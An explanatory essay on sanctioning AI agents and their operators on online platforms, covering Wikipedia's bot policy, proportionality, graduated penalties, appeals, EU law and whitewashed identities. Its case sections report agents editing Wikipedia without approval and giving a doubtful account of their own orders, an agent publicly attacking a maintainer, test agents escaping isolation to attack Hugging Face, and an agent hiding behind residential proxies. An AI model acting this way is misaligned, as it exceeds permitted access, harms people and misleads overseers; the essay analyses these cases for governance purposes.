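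Sanctions only work on such an agent if it has something to lose. Leibo and colleagues propose a "digital peculium", named after the fund that a Roman slave owner could grant a slave for business. The fund also capped the owner's liability. The agent would have registered capital or insurance to pay for damage. Other material sanctions include restricting its access to communication networks, making it pay for computing, and requiring a bank account that stops working when the money runs out. Agents might also need a registration certificate to do business, and a court could revoke it.

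A deposit could work on the marketplace. Suppose Alice's messaging agent has a deposit of $50 and loses 20 cents for every complaint the marketplace upholds. After 250 upheld complaints, the money is gone and the agent has to stop. The marketplace can apply this rule without deciding what Alice intended. But the money comes from Alice or Provider A, so the deposit is a sanction on one of them, capped at $50. If the agent caused $500 of harm, the sellers would have to bear the other $450 or seek it elsewhere.

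Leibo and colleagues recognise that a sanctioned agent could copy itself and obtain new credentials. They compare this to a "phoenix company", which a failed firm's owners set up to escape its debts. People can't replace their bodies and relationships so easily. To make replacement harder for agents, Leibo and colleagues suggest tying each identity to a human operator where there is one, requiring a financial stake, and having the suppliers of base models check a register of sanctioned agents. The last measure would not affect people who run an open model on their own computers.

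A sanction also probably wouldn't improve the agent's behaviour. Leibo and colleagues suggest that sanctions can act as corrective feedback, but the marketplace's refusal of a request doesn't retrain the model. The agent may keep a note of the refusal, but a new session without that note will begin as before. The behaviour will change lastingly only if Alice alters the instructions or permissions, or Provider A alters the software. Stopping the agent is therefore useful in an emergency, but the longer sanction should apply to the user or provider if either is known. If an agent has no identifiable owner, cutting off its money and access may be the only option.

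### How Wikipedia treats bots and their operators

English Wikipedia had rules for automated editing long before people began sending AI agents to the site. Its bot policy, as of 2024, requires each bot to have its own account, with a user page that identifies its operator. The operator needs approval for each task, usually after a supervised trial, and must repair any damage the bot causes. Even if other editors can switch the bot off, the operator remains strictly responsible for everything it does, with no exception for bugs.

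The usual response to a malfunction is mild, however. Under Wikipedia's blocking policy, it works roughly as follows.

1. If only one of the bot's tasks is malfunctioning and the software allows it, editors preferably disable that task and leave the others running.
2. Otherwise, an administrator can block the bot's account. An ordinary account block also covers the internet address that the account last used, and can spread to other accounts that try to edit from there. For a malfunctioning bot, the administrator normally turns this feature off, so that the operator and any other bots at the address can continue editing.
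3. Once the operator has repaired the bot, an administrator should lift the block.

If administrators block an operator for misconduct, they may also block the operator's bots for the same period, because the policy counts a bot's edits as its operator's. The marketplace could follow the same principle. If one of Alice's agents malfunctioned, she would lose that agent until someone fixed it, but if she deliberately sent spam, she could lose all five.

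Wikipedia expects people who propose bots to be editors in good standing with relevant experience, and they can often repair the software themselves, whereas Alice can't repair Provider A's agent. A marketplace with millions of customers also can't supervise a trial for each one, but it could approve providers' products in advance and leave users responsible for their instructions.

### TomWikiAssist

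In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing and writing Wikipedia articles, mainly about AI safety and long-term forecasting. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that volunteers recognised one of its articles as AI-generated on 6 March. The account then disclosed that it was an agent built with Anthropic's Claude and OpenClaw. An editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger Claude's safety features, the agent stopped responding, and another editor blocked the account.

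According to Gizmodo, Wikipedia editors blocked the agent for running unapproved bot scripts. They therefore didn't need a new rule about AI agents. Later in March they adopted a broader guideline on AI-generated text, because the old one had prohibited only articles generated from scratch, as Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* explains.

Within a week, the editor who had blocked the account asked what the agent was for. The agent replied on its talk page, where blocked accounts can usually still write, and gave the full name of its alleged operator. Someone posted the string again, this time without effect. The agent then wrote a complaint accusing an editor of incivility and harassment, and lost access to the talk page as well.

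The agent's blog post about the case, *The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026), calls the block fair. According to the post, the operator set a general direction, let the agent choose the articles and did not review its edits before they went live. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) cites a report by the news site 404 Media that the operator had told the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting. If these accounts are right, careless supervision caused the problem. The operator could have prevented it by applying for approval and reading the articles before they were published.

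But an agent's description of its own orders is weak evidence. The post claims that the string has no effect on the agent's responses, while The Wikipedian reports that the string worked the first time. The post also leaves out the agent's complaint.

The agent named its operator, but that did not make it much easier to hold anyone responsible. Wikipedia has strict rules against revealing users' identities, and the name might have been wrong. The bot policy avoids this difficulty when operators register in advance, but this operator had not registered.

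The case also shows how a person can undo a measure aimed only at the agent. The editor whom the agent had accused found evidence in the software's public change history that the operator had altered the code between the two uses of the string. Unlike the string, the account block did not depend on the operator's cooperation.

On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings and used residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. Editors could block the account, but they had no declared operator to contact because it did not identify itself as an agent.

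Pattison and colleagues support a broad right to delegate, but they consider Wikipedia's response to TomWikiAssist compatible with their principles. They point out that hundreds of similar agents could quickly overwhelm the volunteers who review pages.

### When nobody can find the principal

In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change to Matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post attacking him personally. Its account did not show who was running it, and someone later came forward as its operator but remained anonymous.

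The rule that users answer for their agents was little help to Shambaugh, because he didn't know who the user was. The platform could suspend the agent's account, but this would not necessarily affect the operator's other accounts. When people run agent software themselves, there may also be no provider with a customer record. The model's supplier might be able to identify the paying account, but only if the operator used a hosted model and someone could link the post to that account.

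Platforms can require an agent to have an accountable operator before it publishes or contributes, as Wikipedia does for bots. The operator's name doesn't have to be public, because the platform only needs a reliable way to contact and restrict them. But operators who want to avoid responsibility can pass their agents off as human, so the platform must also be able to act against an account without knowing who operates it. Stopping a banned operator from opening another account is a separate problem.

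### Organisations, sub-agents and shared accounts

When an employee uses an agent for work, the employer is normally the principal, because it chooses the software, sets the permissions and benefits from the results. Suppose a camera dealer has 20 employees and one employee's agent spams sellers. The marketplace could first restrict that employee's agents and notify the dealer, then restrict the whole business only if the dealer did nothing or other employees' agents also began spamming.

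Leibo and colleagues describe a "relational" system that also sanctions the agents supervising a wrongdoer, though less severely, and may put its peers on probation for failing to monitor it. In the dealer's case, this would justify some pressure on a manager who could have changed how the staff used their agents, but it would be harder to justify penalties for 19 colleagues who had no way of knowing what the agent was doing.

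Sometimes an agent misbehaves when no user is involved. Davis Wright Tremaine recounts how, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was both the agents' provider and their principal.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, reported other unauthorised activity by OpenAI's agents that October. According to Greig (2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*), the agents had tried to edit Wikipedia without the disclosure and approval required for bots, and to misuse a citation tool. Under Wikipedia's rules, a bot's operator should identify themselves and repair the damage, and here only OpenAI could do either.

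Agents can also delegate work to other agents. Suppose Alice's messaging agent has a sub-agent from Provider C write its messages, and the sub-agent produces the repeated ones. The marketplace sees only the token it issued to Provider A's agent. It can revoke that token without tracing who delegated to whom, and leave Provider A to settle the matter with Provider C, which gives Provider A a reason to choose its sub-agents carefully. If the sub-agent has its own token, that token should give it no more authority than the agent that engaged it has, and should stop working when the marketplace revokes the original.

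When several people share an account, the marketplace may know which agent acted but not who instructed it. Wikipedia's bot policy addresses a similar problem with bots that take instructions from several people. The operator has to verify who gave each instruction by a method that is hard to fake, and the bot has to publish that person's username. The policy prefers a simpler arrangement in which the bot uses OAuth to edit from the person's own account.

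The marketplace could similarly record which member of a household approved each agent. If the agent that sent spam belonged to Alice's partner, only the partner's agents would face restrictions. If everyone used the same password, the marketplace could only restrict the shared account as a whole. The restrictions would then affect Alice's agents too, which she could have avoided by adding each person as a separate member.

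That reasoning is weaker for someone who depends on a carer to log in and set up the agent, because they may have had no choice but to share their password. The marketplace should therefore give carers their own access before it holds an account holder responsible for sharing a password.

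## What makes a sanction proportionate, and how are mistakes put right?

Once the marketplace has decided that Alice should answer for her agent's messages, it has to choose how much to restrict her and for how long. It may also be wrong about her, so it needs a way to find and undo its mistakes.

### A three-part test

Courts in many countries use a three-part proportionality test to judge whether a restriction on a right is justified. Pattison and colleagues apply the same test to platforms that restrict users' agents.

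1. The restriction must help to achieve its stated aim.
2. No milder restriction would achieve the same aim.
3. The costs of the restriction must not outweigh its benefits.

A restriction can pass the second part and still fail the third. If the marketplace could prevent one unwanted message a month only by refusing all agents, no milder measure would work, but the harm to users would far outweigh the benefit.

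The aim must also be legitimate. Pattison and colleagues accept limiting server load and infrastructure costs, preventing fraud and abuse, protecting other people's privacy, and maintaining safety, for example when an agent tries to buy controlled substances. A platform may also stop an agent from doing something that would be illegal if its user did it, such as insider trading or copyright infringement, provided that it targets that conduct and doesn't restrict other agents. In exceptional cases, it may keep agents out of a space meant for people, such as a support group.

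They regard three other grounds as plausibly illegitimate: locking in users' data, protecting the platform's competitive position, and speculating about what agents might do. To restrict agents, a platform needs evidence of a concrete risk, either from past incidents or from safety tests. The marketplace wouldn't have to wait for a theft if tests had shown that hidden text could make a payment agent pay a stranger.

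Pattison and colleagues say that protecting advertising revenue "may also turn out to be illegitimate", because the law lets people use ad blockers and an agent has much the same effect. This is the least convincing part of their list. Although ad blockers are legal, many sites refuse to serve visitors who use them. Many sites also pay for their servers with advertising revenue, and Pattison and colleagues accept infrastructure costs as a legitimate ground, so a site could cite those costs to defend the same restriction.

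### Testing the measures against Alice

In Alice's case, the aim is to protect sellers from unwanted messages. The table applies the test to each of the marketplace's six measures.

| Measure | Does it serve the aim? | Would something milder work? | Do the benefits outweigh the costs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower messages | Yes | Probably not | Yes, because Alice loses little |
| Human confirmation | Yes, if she reads the messages | Perhaps a cap on messages | Yes, if there are few messages to approve |
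| No messaging by agents | Yes | Usually a cap, unless one has failed or someone has hijacked the agent | Yes, for a short time |
| Suspension of delegated access | Yes, but it also stops her delivery tracker | Yes, removing messaging | Only if the marketplace can't restrict messaging separately |
| Account suspension | Yes | Yes, any of the measures above | Only if she ordered the messages and keeps sending them by hand |
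| Ban | Yes, unless she opens a new account | Yes, a suspension with an end date | Only after serious or repeated deliberate abuse |

The details of a measure can matter as much as its place on this list. A cap of ten messages an hour would still let the agent send 80 in an eight-hour night, some of them to sellers who had already answered. Allowing only one message to each seller until the seller replied would prevent most of the nuisance and barely affect an ordinary buyer. Limiting how fast Alice's agents can read pages would fail the first part of the test, because reading a listing doesn't bother anyone.

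Meta's suspension of an Instagram account in October 2026 shows what can happen when a platform skips the second part. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) reports that Meta suspended the account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, on 17 October, during a national day of action. The account disappeared for about 90 minutes at the height of the events, and its administrators were locked out for several hours. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day it said its security systems had detected a tool built on Anthropic's Claude reading profiles, posts and hashtags in bursts.

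The tool was reading at roughly four times normal human browsing speed, according to The News International's *Meta denies suspending 'No Kings' Instagram account* (2026). Meta said the pattern "resembled automated bot traffic" and apologised for the error (Torff, *Meta Attributes Suspected Bot Activity for No Kings Instagram Suspension*, 2026). Meta has good reason to guard against programs that copy data in bulk, and suspending the account did stop the reading. But a rate limit would have slowed the tool to human speed and left the coalition's page up.

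### Why start with a small penalty?

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared communities that had shared pastures, forests, fisheries or irrigation water for generations. Those that lasted tended to start with small penalties and raise them for serious or repeated offences, a practice known as graduated sanctions. In some Japanese villages, a guard who caught someone breaking the rules on common land might accept some saké as the penalty.

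Ostrom reasoned that people who generally keep the rules still break them occasionally, by mistake or in a bad year. A small penalty reminds them of the rule and reassures their neighbours that someone is watching, whereas a heavy fine may make them resentful and less willing to cooperate. This fits Alice if she was careless. She would probably set a message limit after one warning, and a ban would lose the marketplace a good customer.

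The comparison has limits. Ostrom's villagers often had a say in the rules, and their guards usually answered to them, while Alice has no say in the marketplace's rules. The villagers also often knew one another and couldn't easily return under a new identity, whereas a spammer who opens a new account each time will always look like a first offender.

Graduated sanctions also need useful steps between a warning and a ban. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) found such steps missing on Instagram. The Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, examined the permanent closure of an account whose user had threatened a journalist. Meta had restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but each restriction only stopped the user from broadcasting live, and the threats were in ordinary posts. The Board suggested that a read-only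 period, in which the user could look but not post, would have been more likely to change his behaviour. McConnell, a Board member, calls the sanctions "not sufficiently graduated" in a summary of the case, *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*.

For unwanted messages, the marketplace's steps might be as follows.

1. After the first incident, it limits the messages Alice's agents can send for two weeks and explains why.
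2. If it happens again within a year, her agents can't send any messages for a month.
3. After a third incident, it suspends delegated access for three months.
4. If she then sends the same messages by hand, it suspends her account.

The marketplace should count incidents, not messages. An agent can send 300 messages before Alice wakes up, and if each one counted as an offence, she would go from a first warning to a ban without a chance to correct anything.

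### When does a penalty deter?

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated an offender as someone who compares the gain from an offence with the expected penalty. The penalty deters when *p* × *F* > *G*, where *p* is the probability of detection, *F* the penalty and *G* the gain.

Suppose a camera dealer expects to earn $25 from a night of spam, and the marketplace detects one such night in five. A penalty has to cost the dealer more than $125 to deter them. If the marketplace detected four in five, a penalty above $31.25 would be enough. Better detection therefore allows milder penalties, which do less damage when the marketplace punishes the wrong person.

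This reasoning works less well for Alice if she didn't intend the spam. She gained nothing from it, and her only decision was whether to take precautions. In the earlier example, setting a message cap took her a dollar's worth of effort a month and reduced the chance of an incident from 2% to 0.5%. With a penalty of $150 and the same one-in-five detection, the cap would save her an average of 1.5% × 20% × $150, or 45 cents a month. A penalty that deters the dealer is therefore too small to make the cap worthwhile for Alice. For that, it would have to exceed $333.

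Even this assumes that Alice knows the rule, the risk and the penalty. Many users who connect an agent know none of these, and a penalty can't deter people who haven't heard of it. The marketplace could prevent more accidents by limiting new agents' messages by default and showing users the limit when they connect an agent. Once the marketplace has warned Alice, she knows the risk, so a heavier penalty for a second incident is easier to justify.

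### How many innocent people would a ban hit?

As an illustration, suppose that 1,000,000 accounts on the marketplace use agents and 0.5% of them are abusive, and that a detector catches 95% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Abusive accounts | Innocent accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,750 | 9,950 | 14,700 |
| Not flagged | 250 | 985,050 | 985,300 |
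| All | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 14,700 flagged accounts, 9,950, or 68%, are innocent, because there are 199 innocent accounts for every abusive one.

Whether the marketplace should act on these flags depends on the sanction it uses. Suppose an abusive account would cause $100 of harm if left alone, and slowing it prevents half of that harm while a ban prevents all of it. An innocent user loses $5 worth of time if the marketplace slows their agents and $300 if it bans them.

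| Measure for all flagged accounts | Harm prevented | Cost to innocent users | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing | 4,750 × $50 = $237,500 | 9,950 × $5 = $49,750 | $187,750 gain |
| Ban | 4,750 × $100 = $475,000 | 9,950 × $300 = $2,985,000 | $2,510,000 loss |

The same evidence is therefore strong enough to justify slowing an account but far too weak to justify banning it. On these figures, banning would do more good than slowing only if fewer than about 14.5% of the affected accounts were innocent.

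The marketplace could get below that level by having people review the flagged accounts. If reviewers confirmed 90% of the abusive accounts and wrongly confirmed 2% of the innocent ones, 4,275 abusers and 199 innocent users would remain, making 4.4% of those remaining innocent. This works only if reviewers look at fresh evidence, such as the messages themselves, because a reviewer who sees only the detector's score will tend to repeat its mistakes.

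It could also run the detector only on accounts that sellers had complained about. If 5% of those accounts were abusive, 17% of those flagged would be innocent, even with the same detector. If half the accounts complained about were abusive, that share would fall to about 1%.

The calculation changes if an agent can do most of the harm in one action. Suppose each abusive account is about to steal $1,000 in a single payment. Limiting accounts to one payment an hour would prevent almost none of the theft. A ban would prevent $4.75 million of theft but cost innocent users $2.985 million. If a one-day hold on payments cost each innocent user $20, it would prevent the same thefts at a total cost to innocent users of $199,000, provided the marketplace used the day to identify the abusive accounts.

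### When there is no time for a warning

If Alice's agent sent ten messages a minute and the marketplace gave her a day to respond to a warning, the agent could send another 14,400 messages that day. Some platforms conclude that they should suspend an agent before investigating.

4over, a printing company that also hosts online shops for its customers, requires written approval before a customer connects an AI agent that performs actions on its platform. Under its *Authorized Testing, Automation & AI Use Policy*, if the company detects unapproved automation, it suspends the account, shop or range of internet addresses, then notifies the customer and investigates. "We do not warn before suspending," the company states, and it doesn't try milder measures first. Its reason is that once it can detect a security event, the only safe assumption is that something hostile is happening.

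This is reasonable for a real attack. An intruder may need only minutes to copy customer records, and a warning would give them a reason to hurry. 4over also says that scans and scraping have slowed its service and caused its systems to block customers' shops, so one customer's experiment can temporarily stop others from doing business.

But the policy covers far more than attacks. It treats an assistant that updates a product catalogue like a program that searches for security holes, whatever the customer intended. It even makes customers responsible for tools that scan the platform without their knowledge. Despite the policy's assumption of hostility, 4over evidently expects many of these cases to be accidents. It says in its answers to common questions that it will usually restore access quickly if the activity was unintentional and has stopped.

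A short automatic hold could stop the harm just as quickly and do less damage to someone who made a mistake.

1. The marketplace immediately stops all her agents from sending messages, but leaves their other functions and her own access alone.
2. It notifies her and sends her agents an error that tells them not to retry.
3. A member of staff reviews the evidence within 24 hours, along with anything Alice has sent.
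4. The reviewer lifts the hold or replaces it with a sanction that has an end date.
5. If nobody reviews the case in time, the hold ends automatically and a message cap takes its place.

The last step gives the marketplace a reason to hire enough reviewers. If it held all 14,700 flagged accounts in the same week and each review took ten minutes, it would need about 61 full-time reviewers. Platforms can review cases quickly when they have to. During Brazil's presidential election, according to Wallace, Meta told the country's electoral court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. However, only two campaigns were in the runoff, and doing the same for millions of users would cost much more.

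For spam and suspicious payments, a narrow hold mostly addresses both concerns. It is less suitable when an intruder may have taken over the whole account, because leaving any function open could be dangerous and the automatic expiry would be unsafe. Even a brief hold can do lasting damage at the wrong moment, as when No Kings lost its account for 90 minutes on the day it needed it most. The more time-sensitive the user's activity, the more important it is to stop only the function that is causing trouble.

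### Notice, reasons and a way back

Alice can't correct a mistake unless she knows what the marketplace thinks she did. The Oversight Board recommends that platforms tell users at once which rule they broke, what the penalty is, whether automation played a part and how to appeal. Users should still be able to see the reasons and appeal after losing access to the account. Alice's notice might contain the following.

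| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| What happened | Between 1:10 and 1:45 a.m., your agent from Provider A sent 312 messages, including 41 to sellers who had already replied |
| Rule | Do not send repeated messages to a seller who has replied |
| Measure | Your agents cannot send messages; everything else works |
| Automation | Software applied this hold, and a member of staff will review it |
| End | 2 a.m. tomorrow, unless the reviewer decides otherwise |
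| Appeal | Reply with an explanation, and attach the agent's log if you have it |

The marketplace should send this notice through a channel her agents don't manage, because an agent that sorts her email might file it away or answer it for her.

An appeal also needs a different reviewer, human or automated. The Board warns against rerunning the same automated process on a decision and expecting a different result. It wants users to be able to explain themselves in writing and human review to take priority in borderline cases. The user's explanation matters when an agent is involved because the agent's messages alone don't show what caused them.

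Appealing shouldn't make things worse for the user. Runway, which sells AI video tools, suspends accounts for running automated scripts outside its official developer channel. Under its *Account Suspensions for Usage Violations*, users can appeal by email, but if Runway denies the appeal, it cancels the plan without a refund and the user loses access to the account and everything stored in it. Someone with years of work there might hesitate to appeal. Even if the suspension is justified, Runway could let the user download their files.

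A proportionate sanction should end automatically, and so should its effect on later decisions. Meta's strikes, the marks it puts on an account for breaking rules, expire after a year. If the marketplace kept Alice's first incident on file forever, a second one five years later would look like persistent misconduct.

If Alice was innocent, the marketplace should lift the restriction, delete the incident from her record, restore any items it took off sale and refund fees for the time she couldn't use the service. If it passed her name to anyone else, it should tell them about the mistake. Companies can easily overlook refunds. After Google's OpenClaw suspensions, users complained that the company kept charging them for a service it had blocked.

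### Meta's wrongful bans

In July 2026, The New York Times reported on people who had lost Facebook and Instagram accounts and could not get a person to look at their cases. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) relays the case of Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband. They had nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged their accounts for deletion, alleging fraud and deception. It rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. Meta never identified the post that had broken the rules, according to Notebookcheck's *Instagram*.

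Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material, although hackers had taken over the accounts. She sent identity documents, complained to a US regulator and wrote to Meta employees, but made no progress until a newspaper intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have a human review appeals.

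Meta replied that its new AI moderation tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. The newer tools may well be better, but a lower error rate doesn't help someone who can't get an error corrected, and the number of errors can still be large. McConnell writes that Meta disables billions of accounts a year, many of them for good reason. If one closure in 10,000 were wrong, there would be 100,000 mistakes for every billion accounts closed.

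As Notebookcheck points out, Meta had also said in March that people would keep the leading role in the most critical decisions, such as appeals against account suspensions. What users describe is hard to reconcile with that. None of these bans was reported to involve a delegated agent, but Alice's case would go through the same kind of automated system, and her agent's log would not help her if nobody read it.

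### What EU law guarantees

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users some of these protections by law. Hosting services, which store information for their users, have more duties under the Act than other intermediaries. Online platforms, which also make that information public, have still more. The table summarises five of the Act's articles, using the official text published by the Council of the European Union.

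| Article | Who must comply | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | All intermediary services | Explain in the terms how they restrict information from users, including any use of algorithms and human review; apply those restrictions proportionately |
| 17 | Hosting services | Give reasons by the time a restriction starts, including the facts, the rule, any use of automation and the ways to object |
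| 20 | Online platforms | Accept complaints free of charge for at least six months; have qualified staff supervise the decisions, so that automation never decides alone |
| 21 | Online platforms | Cooperate with an independent dispute body, which normally has 90 days to decide but can't bind either side |
| 23 | Online platforms | Suspend people who often post clearly illegal content, for a reasonable time and after a warning; on the same terms, stop processing reports and complaints from people who often file baseless ones |

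Small companies are generally exempt from the last three articles. Under Article 21, a user pays little or nothing to bring a dispute. A platform that loses must pay the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses, while a user who loses normally doesn't have to pay the platform's costs.

These rights would help Alice only if the marketplace objected to information she provided, because Articles 17 and 20 are limited to such cases. Her messages arguably count as such information, so she could ask for reasons and complain if the marketplace suspended her for them. Article 17 makes an exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", but repeated questions about a price are not usually deceptive, even in high volume. The act also defines an online platform by what it makes public, so it less clearly applies to private messages.

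The articles fit poorly when the platform objects to how someone used the service. If the marketplace suspended Alice because an agent read pages too quickly or she connected an unapproved tool, the reason would be her conduct, not anything she had posted. A European user in the position of the OpenClaw subscribers would face the same difficulty. Article 20 requires platforms to reverse a decision if the user's conduct didn't warrant it, but only in complaints the article already covers.

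Provider-level blocks are even further from the cases the act was written for. When Amazon blocked Muse, it left customers' accounts open and removed nothing they had written, so customers had little basis for a complaint under Articles 17 and 20. Banks and airlines that sell their own services also mostly fall outside these rules, because they don't host information for users in the relevant sense.

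Article 23 requires a warning only before a platform suspends someone for clearly illegal content or stops processing complaints from someone who often files baseless ones. A platform can suspend someone under its own terms without warning. The article offers a useful model for judging agents because it requires platforms to consider the number of violations, their share of everything the user posted, how serious they were and, where possible, what the user intended. For an agent that sends thousands of messages, the share and the intention are often more informative than the number.

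### How often do appeals succeed?

Platforms have reversed almost 50 million, or 30%, of the 165 million moderation decisions that users in the EU appealed through the platforms' own complaint systems, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The rate may have been higher more recently. Maynard calculates in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* that very large platforms at least partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints they decided in the second half of 2025, or 39.1%. The platforms reported these figures themselves, and TikTok, Meta and Google account for most of them.

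Platforms probably make mistakes less often than these reversal rates suggest, because people are more likely to appeal when they believe they did nothing wrong. But some innocent people never appeal, and platforms wrongly reject some appeals. The figures mostly concern posts, and they don't show how often platforms wrongly restrict users' agents.

There is much less evidence on suspended accounts. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies that handle disputes under Article 21, received more than 14,000 requests about account suspensions in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). More than 5,000 were eligible, but platforms supplied the relevant content so rarely that the centre could review fewer than 150. It overturned the platform's decision in 35% of those. In most of the cases it couldn't review, it ruled for the user by default. Such a ruling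 doesn't show that the user was innocent, and the platform doesn't have to follow it.

The centre took 65 days on average to decide a dispute of any kind. A two-week message cap on Alice's agents would expire long before she got an answer. For short sanctions, only the platform's own review can be fast enough to correct a mistake before the sanction ends.

Appeals also can't make up for a bad first decision. If the marketplace banned all 14,700 accounts in the earlier example, a fifth of the innocent users appealed, and 90% of those appeals succeeded, it would restore 1,791 innocent accounts and leave 8,159 banned. Some users who didn't appeal might not have understood the notice, and others might have switched to another marketplace.

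## What stops a banned user from returning with new agents?

A ban achieves little if the banned person can open another account the same evening and connect the same agents to it. Replacing a sanctioned identity with a clean one in this way is called whitewashing. A party can also multiply a limit by secretly holding many accounts or credentials, known as Sybil identities, since ten accounts come with ten message allowances. Cloudflare gives the commercial example of a free week, which is easy to offer to a person but hard to offer to an agent, because one human can start dozens of agents.

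People returned from bans under new accounts and ran several accounts at once before AI agents existed, but agents make both easier. Ten agents can run ten accounts at once, which would take a person a lot of time by hand. A banned user also keeps the agents, whose instructions and records work just as well under a new account. Web Bot Auth doesn't help, because an agent can still abandon one address for another.

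### Why free names make newcomers suspect

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who faked an eating disorder to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members found out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and then to another. In a different group, for parents of premature babies, a hoax made members so wary that they agreed to prove they were parents. Some genuine newcomers found the suspicion off-putting.

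Friedman and Resnick use game theory to show that this drawback is hard to avoid. Their model pairs players at random in each round. Two players who cooperate get one point each. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gets two points, and the partner loses one. If both cheat, neither gets a point. Everyone can see what each name has done before, but players can take a new name for free between rounds. Some players leave after every round, and newcomers replace them.

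If players could not change their names, they could cooperate with everyone except those who had cheated in the previous round. That one round of punishment would keep almost everyone honest. If players can change names freely, a cheater can return as a newcomer and escape punishment. Players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any cheating, but then one person's mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

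A more robust solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues". Established players cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers put up with it because they will be better off once they have a good record. Anyone who cheats and then takes a new name is treated as a newcomer again. If a tenth of the players leave each round, established players have to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time to make a new name unattractive. This lowers the average payoff from 1 to about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does significantly better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes.

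A loss of 5% is small but unevenly spread, because players who stay can recover some of their dues from later newcomers and those who leave early can't. Real communities have similar customs. eBay sellers might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but send goods to an established buyer at once. When people traded cards for the game Magic, the newcomer had to post their cards first.

### When does a ban deter?

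Let *G* be what a user gains by misbehaving before the ban, *C* the price of a new identity, and *L* what the user loses during probation, a period in which a new account has fewer rights. If the marketplace always catches the offender, a ban deters only when

*G* < *C* + *L*.

Suppose a camera dealer earns $40 from a round of spam, a new account costs $2, and probation costs the dealer $10 in lost sales. Returning costs $12, so the dealer makes $28 each round despite the bans. If the marketplace also requires a $30 deposit for each account and keeps it after a ban, returning costs $42 and the dealer loses $2 each round.

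That margin is thin. The table shows the results if the marketplace misses some of the spam, and if it acts sooner without requiring a deposit.

| Case | Dealer's gain | Average cost of replacing the account | Result for the dealer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 account and $10 probation | $40 | $12 | $28 profit |
| The same with a $30 deposit | $40 | $42 | $2 loss |
| With the deposit, but the marketplace catches four rounds in five | $40 | $33.60 | $6.40 profit |
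| No deposit, but the marketplace stops the spam after a quarter of the messages | $10 | $12 | $2 loss |

If four in five rounds are detected, the deposit would have to exceed $38. Stopping the messages sooner works as well as the original deposit and requires nothing from honest users. A low message limit for new accounts has a similar effect, because it reduces what the dealer can earn before anyone complains.

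A ban also destroys any reputation the account has built. If Alice's good ratings are worth $300 to her, losing them deters her far more than the $12 cost of starting again.

### Making an identity harder to replace

The term "Sybil attack" comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, a paper about computer networks with no central authority. Douceur proves that such a network can't reliably tell whether two identities belong to different parties. The network could require each identity to solve a difficult puzzle, but a party with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member could pass as ten members. If the network didn't test everyone at the same moment, that party could pass as any number of members by solving the puzzles one after another. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, which covers 90 papers, found no general solution, although tests of this kind were the most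 common proposal.

The marketplace has central authority only over its own accounts. To learn whether two accounts belong to the same person, it usually has to rely on a party that has checked the holder's identity, such as a bank or a government. Otherwise, it can require money or effort to open each new account.

| Remedy | How well it binds | Who carries the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | Weakly, unless new accounts can do little harm | Every honest newcomer |
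| Deposit | Well, if it exceeds the gain from misconduct | People short of cash; anyone the platform bans by mistake |
| Payment card | Moderately, since one person may have several | People without a card; households that share one |
| Government identity | Strongly | People without documents or with good reason to hide their names |
| Proof of a unique human | Strongly, if people don't lend their credentials | People who can't reach the check or don't accept it |
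| Vouching by members | Only as well as sponsors choose carefully | People who know no members |

Probation can be wasteful because most of the burden may fall on honest newcomers. Suppose 1,000 people open accounts in a week and 20 of them are returning after a ban. A probation that costs each person $10 takes $9,800 from the honest newcomers and $200 from the returning users, who will still come back if they can each earn $40. Friedman and Resnick also find that starting newcomers on low stakes is less efficient than having them pay established members, because the payment benefits someone. In their model, however, a newcomer deals with one person per round, whereas an agent can write to several hundred people in a night. The marketplace therefore has a better reason to restrict new accounts' messages than it would in their model, but no comparable reason to restrict their searches.

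Deposits spare honest users most of this cost because they get the money back. At 4% interest, tying up $30 for a year costs $1.20. Friedman and Resnick prefer plain entry fees in one respect, because a deposit requires a central authority to decide who forfeits it. A marketplace already makes such decisions, but it shouldn't profit from them, so forfeited deposits should go to the sellers the spam affected.

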